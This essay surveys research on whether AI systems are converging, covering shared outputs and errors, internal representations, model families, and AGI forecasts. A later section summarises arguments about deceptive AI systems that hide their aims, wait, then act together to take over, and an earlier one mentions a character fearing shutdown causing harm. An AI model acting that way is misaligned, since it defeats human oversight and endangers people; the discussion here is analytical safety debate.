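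The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers appeared to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in the original answers they had, and found weaving in only 3 percent and rivers in 90 percent. They also collected 750 new answers from 15 newer models. Of the 617 that used a single metaphor, 85 percent chose the river. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, by a formula that gives rare metaphors more weight than the sum of squares does, so the answers were slightly more uniform than an even split between two metaphors. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

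People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models may be repeating a human habit. Neither study measured how varied people's answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different company. The table shows the average difference between two respondents' answers, where 0 means the answers were the same.

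| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for common objects | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| The same test, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| A chain of up to 20 associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but their answers tended to resemble one another more than the people's did. Part of this gap seems to come from how models phrase things, since counting only one-word answers cuts it from 0.28 to 0.14. Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the highest score raised the variety of their answers on the first test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the people's.

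Wenger and Kenett also compared five of Meta's Llama models. The average difference between them was 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models. In this test, switching to another company's model added hardly any more variety than switching to another Llama. The sample was too small to rule out a modest gap between the two groups, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Users can get some variety by asking for it. Schaeffer and colleagues told each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, this made each model's answers 66 percent more varied but increased the differences between models by only 26 percent. By another measure, the differences between models didn't increase. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise either, so some of the added variety may have been only in the wording.

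### Shared mistakes

If two pupils both write that 7 × 8 is 54, their teacher may suspect copying, but she would have no reason to if both had correctly written 56. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to pairs of models by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. One set of results covered 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, a public ranking run at Stanford. The other covered 349 models and 12,032 questions from a ranking on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

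When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The Helm estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60 percent of the questions they both missed. Coming from the same company would add about 2 percentage points. For two models from different companies that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74 percent. On Hugging Face, having the same maker or the same design mattered somewhat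 more than accuracy. Still, the Helm result gives some reason to doubt that competition between the best laboratories will produce variety.

Shared mistakes may also reveal connections that companies haven't disclosed. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 percent of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100, and chose different wrong answers on only about four of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the models. The figures don't prove a link, but independently trained models would be very unlikely to match so closely.

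In a simulation, 20 employers each interviewed their top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good judges should agree about them. But an applicant whom the models underrate in the same way gains little by applying to other employers.

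Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of whom worked on the original study, raise a serious objection to all such figures. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, they point out that questions differ in difficulty. Suppose that two models are each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors were independent and all questions were equally hard, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58 percent of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). Now suppose that each model gets 95 percent right on an easy half of the questions and 45 percent right on a hard half. Each model's overall accuracy is still 70 percent, but the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong rises to about 70 percent, although neither model's errors depend on the other's.

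Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. Jo and colleagues allowed for this by estimating a difficulty for each answer choice. Much of the apparent excess agreement on Helm then disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

The researchers don't conclude that the models are independent, because they had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, even those seemed nearly independent, and the similarity appeared once they added other companies' models for comparison. They leave the question open for Helm, but conclude that some excess agreement is real on Hugging Face, where the models are more diverse. Testing people on the same questions might help, since a question that only machines find hard would suggest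 a shared defect, but researchers would have to decide which people to test.

Forecasting results need similar care, because models' errors can be highly correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which raises the correlation. If two forecasters know nothing and choose their probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the events happen, their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86 (0.25/0.29). The models may well think alike, but the reported correlations alone don't show it.

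### Likeness inside the models

Two models might give the same answer for different reasons, so some researchers compare what happens inside them. A network represents a photograph or a sentence as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as networks improve, the arrangements of these points become more alike across networks and approach a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

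The main measure compares which items two models place close together. Suppose two models process the same 1,000 photographs, one of which shows a lighthouse. If four of the ten photographs closest to the lighthouse in the first model are also among the ten closest in the second, that photograph scores 0.4. The pair's score is the average over all the photographs. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance (10/999).

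Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models in this way and found that the models that did well on a range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They also compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled an image model's arrangement of the pictures, even though many of the language models had never processed an image.

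Their explanation gives defenders of the one-form view a reason to expect general models to converge. Each additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, so a model that has to do many tasks well has fewer options than a specialised one. This fits their finding that the representations in CLIP, a family of image models trained with captions, became less similar to those in language models after further training to sort images into fixed categories.

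However, larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. Some similarity measures rise when models use longer lists of numbers to represent their inputs, even if the models are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks get a higher best score by chance.

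Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items so that they no longer matched, recalculating the scores and using the results to set a new zero point. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

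Researchers were still arguing about this in autumn 2026. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between local agreement and weak overall similarity is hard to interpret. In October, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction itself can remove the overall trend because of how it handles the best match between layers. If they are right, convergence in overall structure remains possible but unproven.

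*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that there is no agreement on what they are converging to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. On one common measure, untrained networks had a similarity of 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from using the same network design and that training pushes models apart. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure is inflated by size, so the exact figures may not mean much. A more useful finding is that the similarity was concentrated in the early stages, where a network takes in the question, and did not extend to how it worked out the answer.

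Models could therefore represent the world in similar ways and still behave differently, just as two doctors may agree about which diseases resemble each other but prescribe different treatments.

### Families and versions

Some models are alike because one was developed from the other. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees linking each adapted model to the one its developer had started from. The families vary widely in size and some are very large, so many of the 1.86 million models are related.

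Laufer and colleagues borrowed methods from evolutionary biology, treating each model's recorded traits, such as its licence and languages, as if they were genes. Models in the same family shared more traits than unrelated models did. Traits also tended to change in particular directions as developers adapted models. Licences became more permissive, which is surprising because developers might be expected to keep the restrictions they inherit. Multilingual models tended to become English-only. Model descriptions became shorter and relied more on templates.

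Many adapted models support fewer languages than their parents, which counts against the hope that cheap adaptation will suit every taste. But these traits come from developers' descriptions of their models, and a model can behave very differently from its parent even if its description stays the same.

Related models tend to behave alike. When Jo and colleagues looked for patterns in the Hugging Face answers, the models fell into two groups, which seemed to reflect who had made them and what they were built from rather than how good they were at mathematics or reading. In the Helm results, when a Llama model that accepts images and a related, earlier text-only Llama were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. The two are different products for a customer who wants a photograph described, but nearly the same for one with a history question.

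Companies also sell versions of one model with different safeguards, the controls that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are an example. The difference is irrelevant to someone who wants a recipe, but it may matter a great deal to a security researcher who needs a working attack to test a company's defences. The two are different kinds of AI if we classify them by what users can get from them, but the same kind if we classify them by base model.

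Safeguards can make products differ without adding any new ability, and a company can add or remove them far more quickly than it can train another base model. Tests on harmless questions, such as requests for metaphors, can miss such differences, even though they matter to some customers.

### Characters and the networks that play them

Whether a character is a kind of AI is harder to settle. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues that chatbots are best understood as playing parts, an idea he developed with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A language model learns to continue all kinds of text, including conversations between all kinds of people. The instructions and the conversation so far indicate what kind of person is speaking, and the model produces what such a person might say next.

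Shanahan and his coauthors suggest that at any moment a model could continue as any of several characters that fit the conversation, and that the range narrows as the conversation goes on. They compare this to the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot may say it has thought of something without having settled on anything. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then has it generate that reply again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

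On this account, the pirate and the therapist are performances by one model. They draw on the same knowledge and would probably make many of the same mistakes on the Helm questions. Shanahan and his coauthors warn, however, that a chatbot playing a character who fears being switched off could do real harm if it had access to email or a bank account. The effect on the person harmed would be much the same whether or not the fear was genuine.

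Even if we compare only characters, a character must be stable to count as a kind, and one that disappears after an hour of conversation hardly does. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this stability in *The Assistant Axis* by having three open models play 275 roles and recording the activity inside the networks. In that activity, the roles differed mainly in how close they were to the helpful assistant that companies train models to be. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity away from the assistant, the model became more likely to take on another identity.

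Ordinary conversation could have a similar effect. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with programming, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or focused on the model's own nature. Keeping their internal activity within its usual range roughly halved the rate of harmful answers to prompts designed to draw them out of character, with little or no loss of ability.

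These results suggest that a trained character is a real feature of the network that researchers can locate and strengthen, but that it is less fixed than a human personality. If larger commercial models behave the same way, the makers of companion systems have the most reason to worry, because their customers pay for long emotional conversations, while the maker of a coding agent can rely on its character remaining stable.

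### The supply of new designs

If existing models are growing alike, future variety depends partly on whether researchers are still trying other approaches. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022, revised from a 2020 paper), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos examined AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before formal publication. They used a topic model, a program that identifies topics from words that tend to appear together and estimates how much of each paper belongs to each topic. They then used several measures of diversity to calculate how evenly the research was spread over the topics.

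The 2020 paper "A Narrowing of AI Research?" found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years. Papers with authors from private companies tended to cover a narrower range of topics than academic papers and to be more influential. The companies concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, on the social effects of AI and on uses in fields such as health.

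Klinger and colleagues describe several ways a field can settle on one design before anyone knows whether it is the best. High fixed costs encourage companies to use their existing technology as widely as possible. Other people then develop skills and equipment that suit the leading design. Deep learning, for example, benefited from graphics chips developed for video games. Its success attracted money for more data and chips, which made it harder for other methods to catch up. Individual researchers also have little reason to keep working on an unpopular method, because most of the benefit would go to other people if it eventually worked.

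This is evidence about research topics, not products. Papers on deep learning can lead to a weather model, a chess program and a chatbot, which differ in almost everything a user cares about. The study also found stagnation rather than decline, and it predates ChatGPT. The money that has since gone into language models may well have narrowed the field further. But coding agents now make it easier to try an unusual idea, at least on a small scale.

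Unpopular designs can also survive for a long time before they become useful. Backpropagation, the method networks use to learn from their errors, was mathematics with few practical results for decades, until computers became fast enough. In a 2017 interview quoted by Klinger and colleagues, the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum said he hoped the same would happen to his and his students' work, though he thought it might take another couple of decades.

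## What each view implies for forecasts

An unpopular design can survive with a single determined backer, so a forecast that nobody will build some kind of AI must hold for every developer who could build it. Suppose this kind loses money, and each of 500 developers independently has a 1 percent chance of building it anyway. The chance that none of them builds it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 99 percent. If only five developers could build it, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent.

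The fact that nobody needs a machine is therefore weak evidence that it will never exist, unless building it stays so expensive that very few can try. Even then, the chance that someone builds it grows over time. If the 1 percent is each developer's chance per year, the chance that at least one of five developers succeeds reaches 50 percent after about 14 years.

The developers' decisions aren't fully independent, though. They face similar laws, and they may all run into the same technical obstacle. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the machine is impossible, and that if it is possible, each developer has a 10 percent chance of building it. Each developer's overall chance is still 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of 500 builds it falls from 99 percent to 10 percent. With five developers, it falls only from 4.9 percent to 4.1 percent.

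Differences between developers have the opposite effect. If 495 of the 500 would never build the machine and the other five certainly would, the average chance that a developer builds it is again 1 percent, but the machine is certain to exist. Simon, the reader, in effect claimed this when he told Stross he could name half a dozen willing builders.

Independence is a fairly good assumption for characters and adapted models, because thousands of people can adapt an open model without asking anyone for money or permission. Chen-9B was made this way. The assumption is poor for base models, since the few companies that can afford to train one hire similar people and copy each other's successes. An odd companion is therefore almost certain to exist, but these companies may never build an odd base model.

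We can know that someone will build a kind of machine and still know very little about what share of people will use it. With 500 developers, we should expect about five to build the unprofitable machine. If each finds 1,000 users in a market of a billion, the machine's share of users is 0.0005 percent. Someone forecasting wages can ignore it, but someone forecasting attacks on computer networks may not be able to, because a few users with a capable enough machine could do a lot of damage.

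### Questions written for a single machine

Many forecasts of AGI assume that it will arrive as one system. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on a public forecasting website, accepts only "a single unified software system" that can pass four tests:

- It must do well enough in conversation to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell machines from people.
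- It must get at least 90 percent on questions about what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to.
- It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages.
- It must learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" means, for example, that the system can explain its SAT answers or name objects in the game while playing. Four specialised programs that each passed one test wouldn't count, even if a company sold them as one product. A general model that handed the game to a specialised player would be harder to judge. The question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle disputed cases by majority vote, so the date could depend on what they consider a single system.

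This is an older wording of Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI. A harder question also requires a single unified system. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, that system must pass a two-hour conversation with judges trying to show that it is an AI, and be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari with suitable robotic equipment. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market, resolves by the same criteria, so it has the same assumption built in.

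In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 3, 2027 for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030 for the harder question. In March, the median for the harder question had been September 2032. The range for weakly general AI started on September 23, 2026. It can include a past date because the question resolves to when somebody first described the winning system in public, and the judges may decide later that it qualifies.

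Metaculus forecasters also expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, about ten months before the first general AI. Only 357 people forecast superintelligence, compared with about 1,900, and adding medians this way is only approximate. But the odd order could be right, because a system might outthink everybody before it could assemble a model car.

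Other questions assume that a single group will build the first AGI. Metaculus forecasters gave an 87 percent chance that the research group responsible would belong to a for-profit corporation, and an 11 percent chance that it would belong to a government project. If general ability came from thousands of companies' systems working together, no single group would be responsible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey that defined AGI by results. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarises the definition as beating a professional in the top tenth at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. This summary doesn't require a single system, so a large collection of specialised ones would apparently qualify if it were cheap enough. The cost limit could still rule some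 collections out. For work that people do at $60 an hour, the limit would be $300 an hour, and a team of 40 agents at $10 an hour each would cost $400.

The median expert in that survey expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group considered 80 percent likely. The experts' forecast therefore implies a roughly 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

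The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes predictions about a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition counts all AI used for coding, so thirty specialised tools could meet it together.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes this milestone as the full automation of coding, but AI could meet the definition before then. For example, a company might produce 50 units of software a year with engineers alone, 60 with AI alone and 200 with both. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, even though adding them to the AI more than triples its output.

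The group's dates have moved earlier during 2026. Lee reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its leaders, forecast 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi reports that by November the group thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to do all AI research by itself in 2027. Zvi himself puts the chance a little under 50 percent. A system that could do all AI research could presumably do the coding too.

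Although the definition allows for many systems, the evidence behind the dates came largely from single models. The original version of the group's forecasting model relied on tests by METR, which measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. If companies get more from teams of agents than from any one model, this method could give dates that are too late. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such methods give dates that are too early. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than a benchmark.

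A forecast can also leave the form open by not defining what it predicts. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report* for 2026 with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report grades its predictions every year, and that it scored two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But "AGI 2027" comes with no definition of AGI, so nobody can say in advance what would make it right.

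| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date | If many systems share the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One unified system that passes four tests | September 2027 | Doesn't count |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One unified system that can also direct a robot | November 2030 | Doesn't count |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better results than leading professionals, at a limited cost | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Apparently counts |
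| AI Futures Project | AI that a company values above its engineers | Probably by the end of 2027 | Counts |
| *State of AI Report* | Not defined | 2027 | Unclear |

These dates can't be averaged into a single forecast of AGI, and they differ even more under the many-kinds view. Suppose AI reaches professional level in ten fields, one each year from 2028 to 2037. A question that requires half of the fields resolves in 2032, one that requires 90 percent in 2036, and one that requires all of them in 2037. If one general system reached that level in every field at about the same time, all three questions would resolve at about the same time. People who expect many kinds of AI should therefore forecast particular jobs and be suspicious of any single date for AGI.

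### If most advanced systems are near-copies

Forecasts of safety also depend on whether machine intelligence takes one form or many. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Evan Hubinger (2020) asks how similar advanced systems will be during the period when AI overtakes people. He is most interested in whether they will be similarly aligned, that is, alike in whether they try to do what people want.

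Hubinger expects advanced AI systems to be very similar to one another, for reasons close to the shared-base view. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so whoever has trained one can afford to run many copies and will fine-tune them for new jobs. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train their own. A rival government may insist on having its own system, but a failed training run is so expensive that it will probably copy a method that has already worked. Developers will also use the first advanced system to help build the next, which may then turn out about as safe or unsafe as the first. Reckless developers will eventually be able to build an equivalent, but by then the leading systems will be far ahead.

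If machine intelligence takes one form, advanced systems will tend to be safe or unsafe together. Suppose twenty companies each use an advanced system with a 10 percent chance of being unsafe. If the systems are independent, the chance that all twenty are safe is only 12 percent (0.9²⁰), and the chance that all twenty are unsafe is practically zero. If they are copies, those chances are 90 percent and 10 percent. On average, two systems are unsafe in either case.

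Variety is safer if the safe systems can contain a few unsafe ones, but more dangerous if a single unsafe system can cause a disaster. Hubinger concludes that getting the first advanced system right is critical, because people may have no safe systems to use against unsafe ones.

A reader replied that forecasters should always specify what systems will have in common. The reader expected all systems to use the same algorithms but different fine-tuning data, and thought safety depended a lot on the fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly directs it to a task without changing whether it is really trying to do what people ask.

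Some evidence now supports the reader's view. Anthropic used extra training to make Claude less agreeable, so models with a common origin can differ in at least one trait that matters for safety. But Hubinger was more concerned with aims that a model might hide, and a change in agreeableness doesn't show that those aims have changed.

Near-copies also won't necessarily cooperate. People are built much alike and still fight. Two copies of one model could conflict if one represents a buyer and the other a seller. Hubinger accepted that systems serving different people would have different preferences, but he was less worried about bargaining between them than about bargaining with a misaligned machine.

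Hubinger and the reader disagreed at greatest length about whether there would be warnings. Hubinger argues that if all deceptive systems have similar goals, they can wait and then act together, so people may not see a harmful but survivable example of deception before that. The reader thought this unlikely unless AI's abilities jumped suddenly, since people constantly deceive each other on a small scale and get caught. Assuming there was no such jump and nobody had solved the problem by then, the reader estimated a 90 percent chance of an incident comparable to a crime, 60 percent for one that did a lot of damage, and 20 percent for a failed attempt to take over the world.

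Another participant compared the situation to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The crew members keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain gets no warning even though their strength grew gradually. This is a good reason not to count on seeing a failed takeover, but a weaker reason to expect no warning at all, because a machine with a small goal, such as taking a company's money, may gain little by waiting.

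Participants also looked to history, where competitors in the same period tend to settle on similar designs. Nearly all fighter planes in the First World War were biplanes, and nearly all in the Second were metal monoplanes, whichever country built them. The Manhattan Project is a partial exception, because it developed two types of atomic bomb at once and both worked. But fighter planes all do the same job, and vehicles in general vary enormously, so the comparison supports Hubinger only if most advanced AI systems do similar work.

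One answer was that rival groups would each need the same set of specialists, just as rival armies all have trucks, planes and ships. The groups would then be alike overall, even if their individual machines differed. This argument holds only if each group can make every type of specialist loyal. If engineers knew how to make chatbots safe but didn't know how to do the same for systems trained by trial and error to make money, they could face a rogue money-making system with no safe equivalent on their own side.

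Hubinger's conclusions would mostly not hold in a world of AI services like the one Drexler described. Systems trained in different ways would be less able to coordinate, any of them could provide a warning about the rest, and the first system would matter less.

Having few base models also makes progress less predictable. Suppose that base models improve independently, and that each one's yearly improvement has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average improvement, weighted by use, then has a standard deviation of 10/√*N*, where *N* is the effective number of base models. With 100 effective base models, it would be 1 point, so forecasters could be fairly confident about the average. In the earlier imaginary market, which had five products but only 1.2 effective base models, it would be about 9 points. A forecaster who mistook the five products for independent systems would calculate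 less than 6 points and be too confident.

### If ability is spread over many systems

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, another looks for news and company filings, another extracts the figures and another writes code to analyse them. The planner then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

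The main economic argument for many forms of machine intelligence is that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right agent. The savings in the home-automation trial support this argument.

The other part of the argument is that single models are too uneven. In 2025, models could answer questions at the level of a doctoral student and then make silly mistakes on easier ones, and most failed at software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. This unevenness may not last. Todd (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everybody had expected slower progress. If single models keep improving this quickly,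 one may become general before any group does.

A patchwork could also be made of one kind of AI. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents might be copies of a single base model, which would help them work together. In Qi and colleagues' simulated market, for example, all the specialists ran on one model. The patchwork hypothesis is therefore compatible with the shared-base view, and even with the one-form view if the agents differ only in their instructions.

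The main consequence for forecasters is that a patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival". Abilities could build up gradually as companies connect more agents, or jump when somebody introduces better software for dividing up the work. Such a jump wouldn't require a new model, so a forecaster who follows only model releases would miss it. Tomašev and colleagues expect the timing to depend on how cheaply companies can connect and deploy agents, so shared standards for communication between agents could bring AGI forward as much as better models do.

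They suggest watching for networks that regularly solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects, and for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information. This is a sensible way to detect cooperation but an awkward definition of AGI. If one member learned to do everything by itself, the network would no longer meet the test, even though the network's abilities would have grown. The test also doesn't specify how wide the range of subjects must be.

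Tomašev and colleagues would count a network as general intelligence in a weaker sense even if it hired people for narrow jobs, provided the machines set the goals and coordinated the work. Such a network would not meet the criteria of either Metaculus question, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel might disagree for years about whether it qualified.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that it is almost certainly wrong to imagine the singularity as one enormous mind improving itself. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the economy, but the system he worked in achieved more than he could have alone. The authors expect the next leap to come from billions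 of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents.

Their most surprising evidence comes from single models. When DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model work on a hard problem, they produce something like a debate between several points of view, with questions and corrections. Evans and colleagues report that strengthening this pattern made the answers more accurate. The pattern grew when training rewarded correct answers, although nobody had trained the models to debate.

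This is evidence that reasoning benefits from disagreement, but not that we will have many kinds of AI. The whole debate takes place in one model, which a company can sell as one product. The number of agents is also a poor guide to the number of kinds, because a trillion copies of one agent would have an effective number of kinds of 1, however much they talked to each other.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to working in parallel and having members with different specialities. A company that needs a million documents read can run more copies of one model. It needs different kinds of AI only when the copies would all miss the same thing, and even then, giving the copies different instructions may be enough. Models from rival companies often choose the same wrong answer, so buying from several companies may add less diversity than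 it appears to.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

The predictions Stross, Kelly and Tim Tyler made about the form of AI can be compared with events up to autumn 2026, but none had a deadline early enough for a final verdict.

Stross's most definite forecast from 2011, quoted on Overcoming Bias, was that there would be no takeoff, hard or slow, and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst", only "increasingly solicitous machines defining our environment". He was right about the solicitous machines, and some have been too eager to please. He was also mostly right that products would have no motives of their own.

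Stross's forecast about speed looks much weaker. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress the most, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Zvi sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027. The best evidence for slower progress is Naam's data, which show that the length of tasks AI completes reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. Progress could be slower than those forecasts and still be very fast. Stross could be right that no runaway improvement will happen in his lifetime, but few people who follow AI closely would now call that a safe prediction.

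Kelly's 2017 forecast of many hundreds of new species of thinking does well if it means that many kinds will exist, but so far it does badly if it means that use will be spread widely among them. Developers have posted well over a million models on Hugging Face, including specialised ones for weather and proteins. But in the market for language models that app developers use, the effective number of makers may be as low as two. Kelly also compared a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none as well as a specialised tool. That was reasonable in 2017 and still holds for forecasting the weather, but no longer for programming or mathematics.

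Tyler made a more specific prediction in *On General Machine Intelligence Strategies*, the transcript of an undated video. He expected the first superintelligent machine to come from a large organisation with a narrow mission, most likely a search engine, an investment firm or a security agency such as the American NSA, because such organisations have the money and the motive, and excelling at their narrow problem would eventually require broad intelligence. "Breadth comes later," he said, comparing the process to a wedge, which has to be narrow at the tip. He also thought these organisations' machines would get an early advantage by doing things people are bad at instead of competing with cheap human labour.

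He was right that money would matter, and he picked plausible organisations. Google, which started as a search engine, is a leading AI developer, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. But both build general models, and OpenAI never had a narrow business. General models also compete directly with people in writing, programming and conversation.

Forecasting and trading show the order of events well, since investment was one of Tyler's own examples. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI superforecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that guides it through research. One founder said his had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 percent. Both results are self-reported, and the second could be luck.

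In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated that general models were only about six months behind specialised forecasters. Developers of these forecasters started with a general model and added the specialised part afterwards, the reverse of Tyler's wedge. An investment firm could still be the first to build a superintelligent machine, but it would probably start from a general model.
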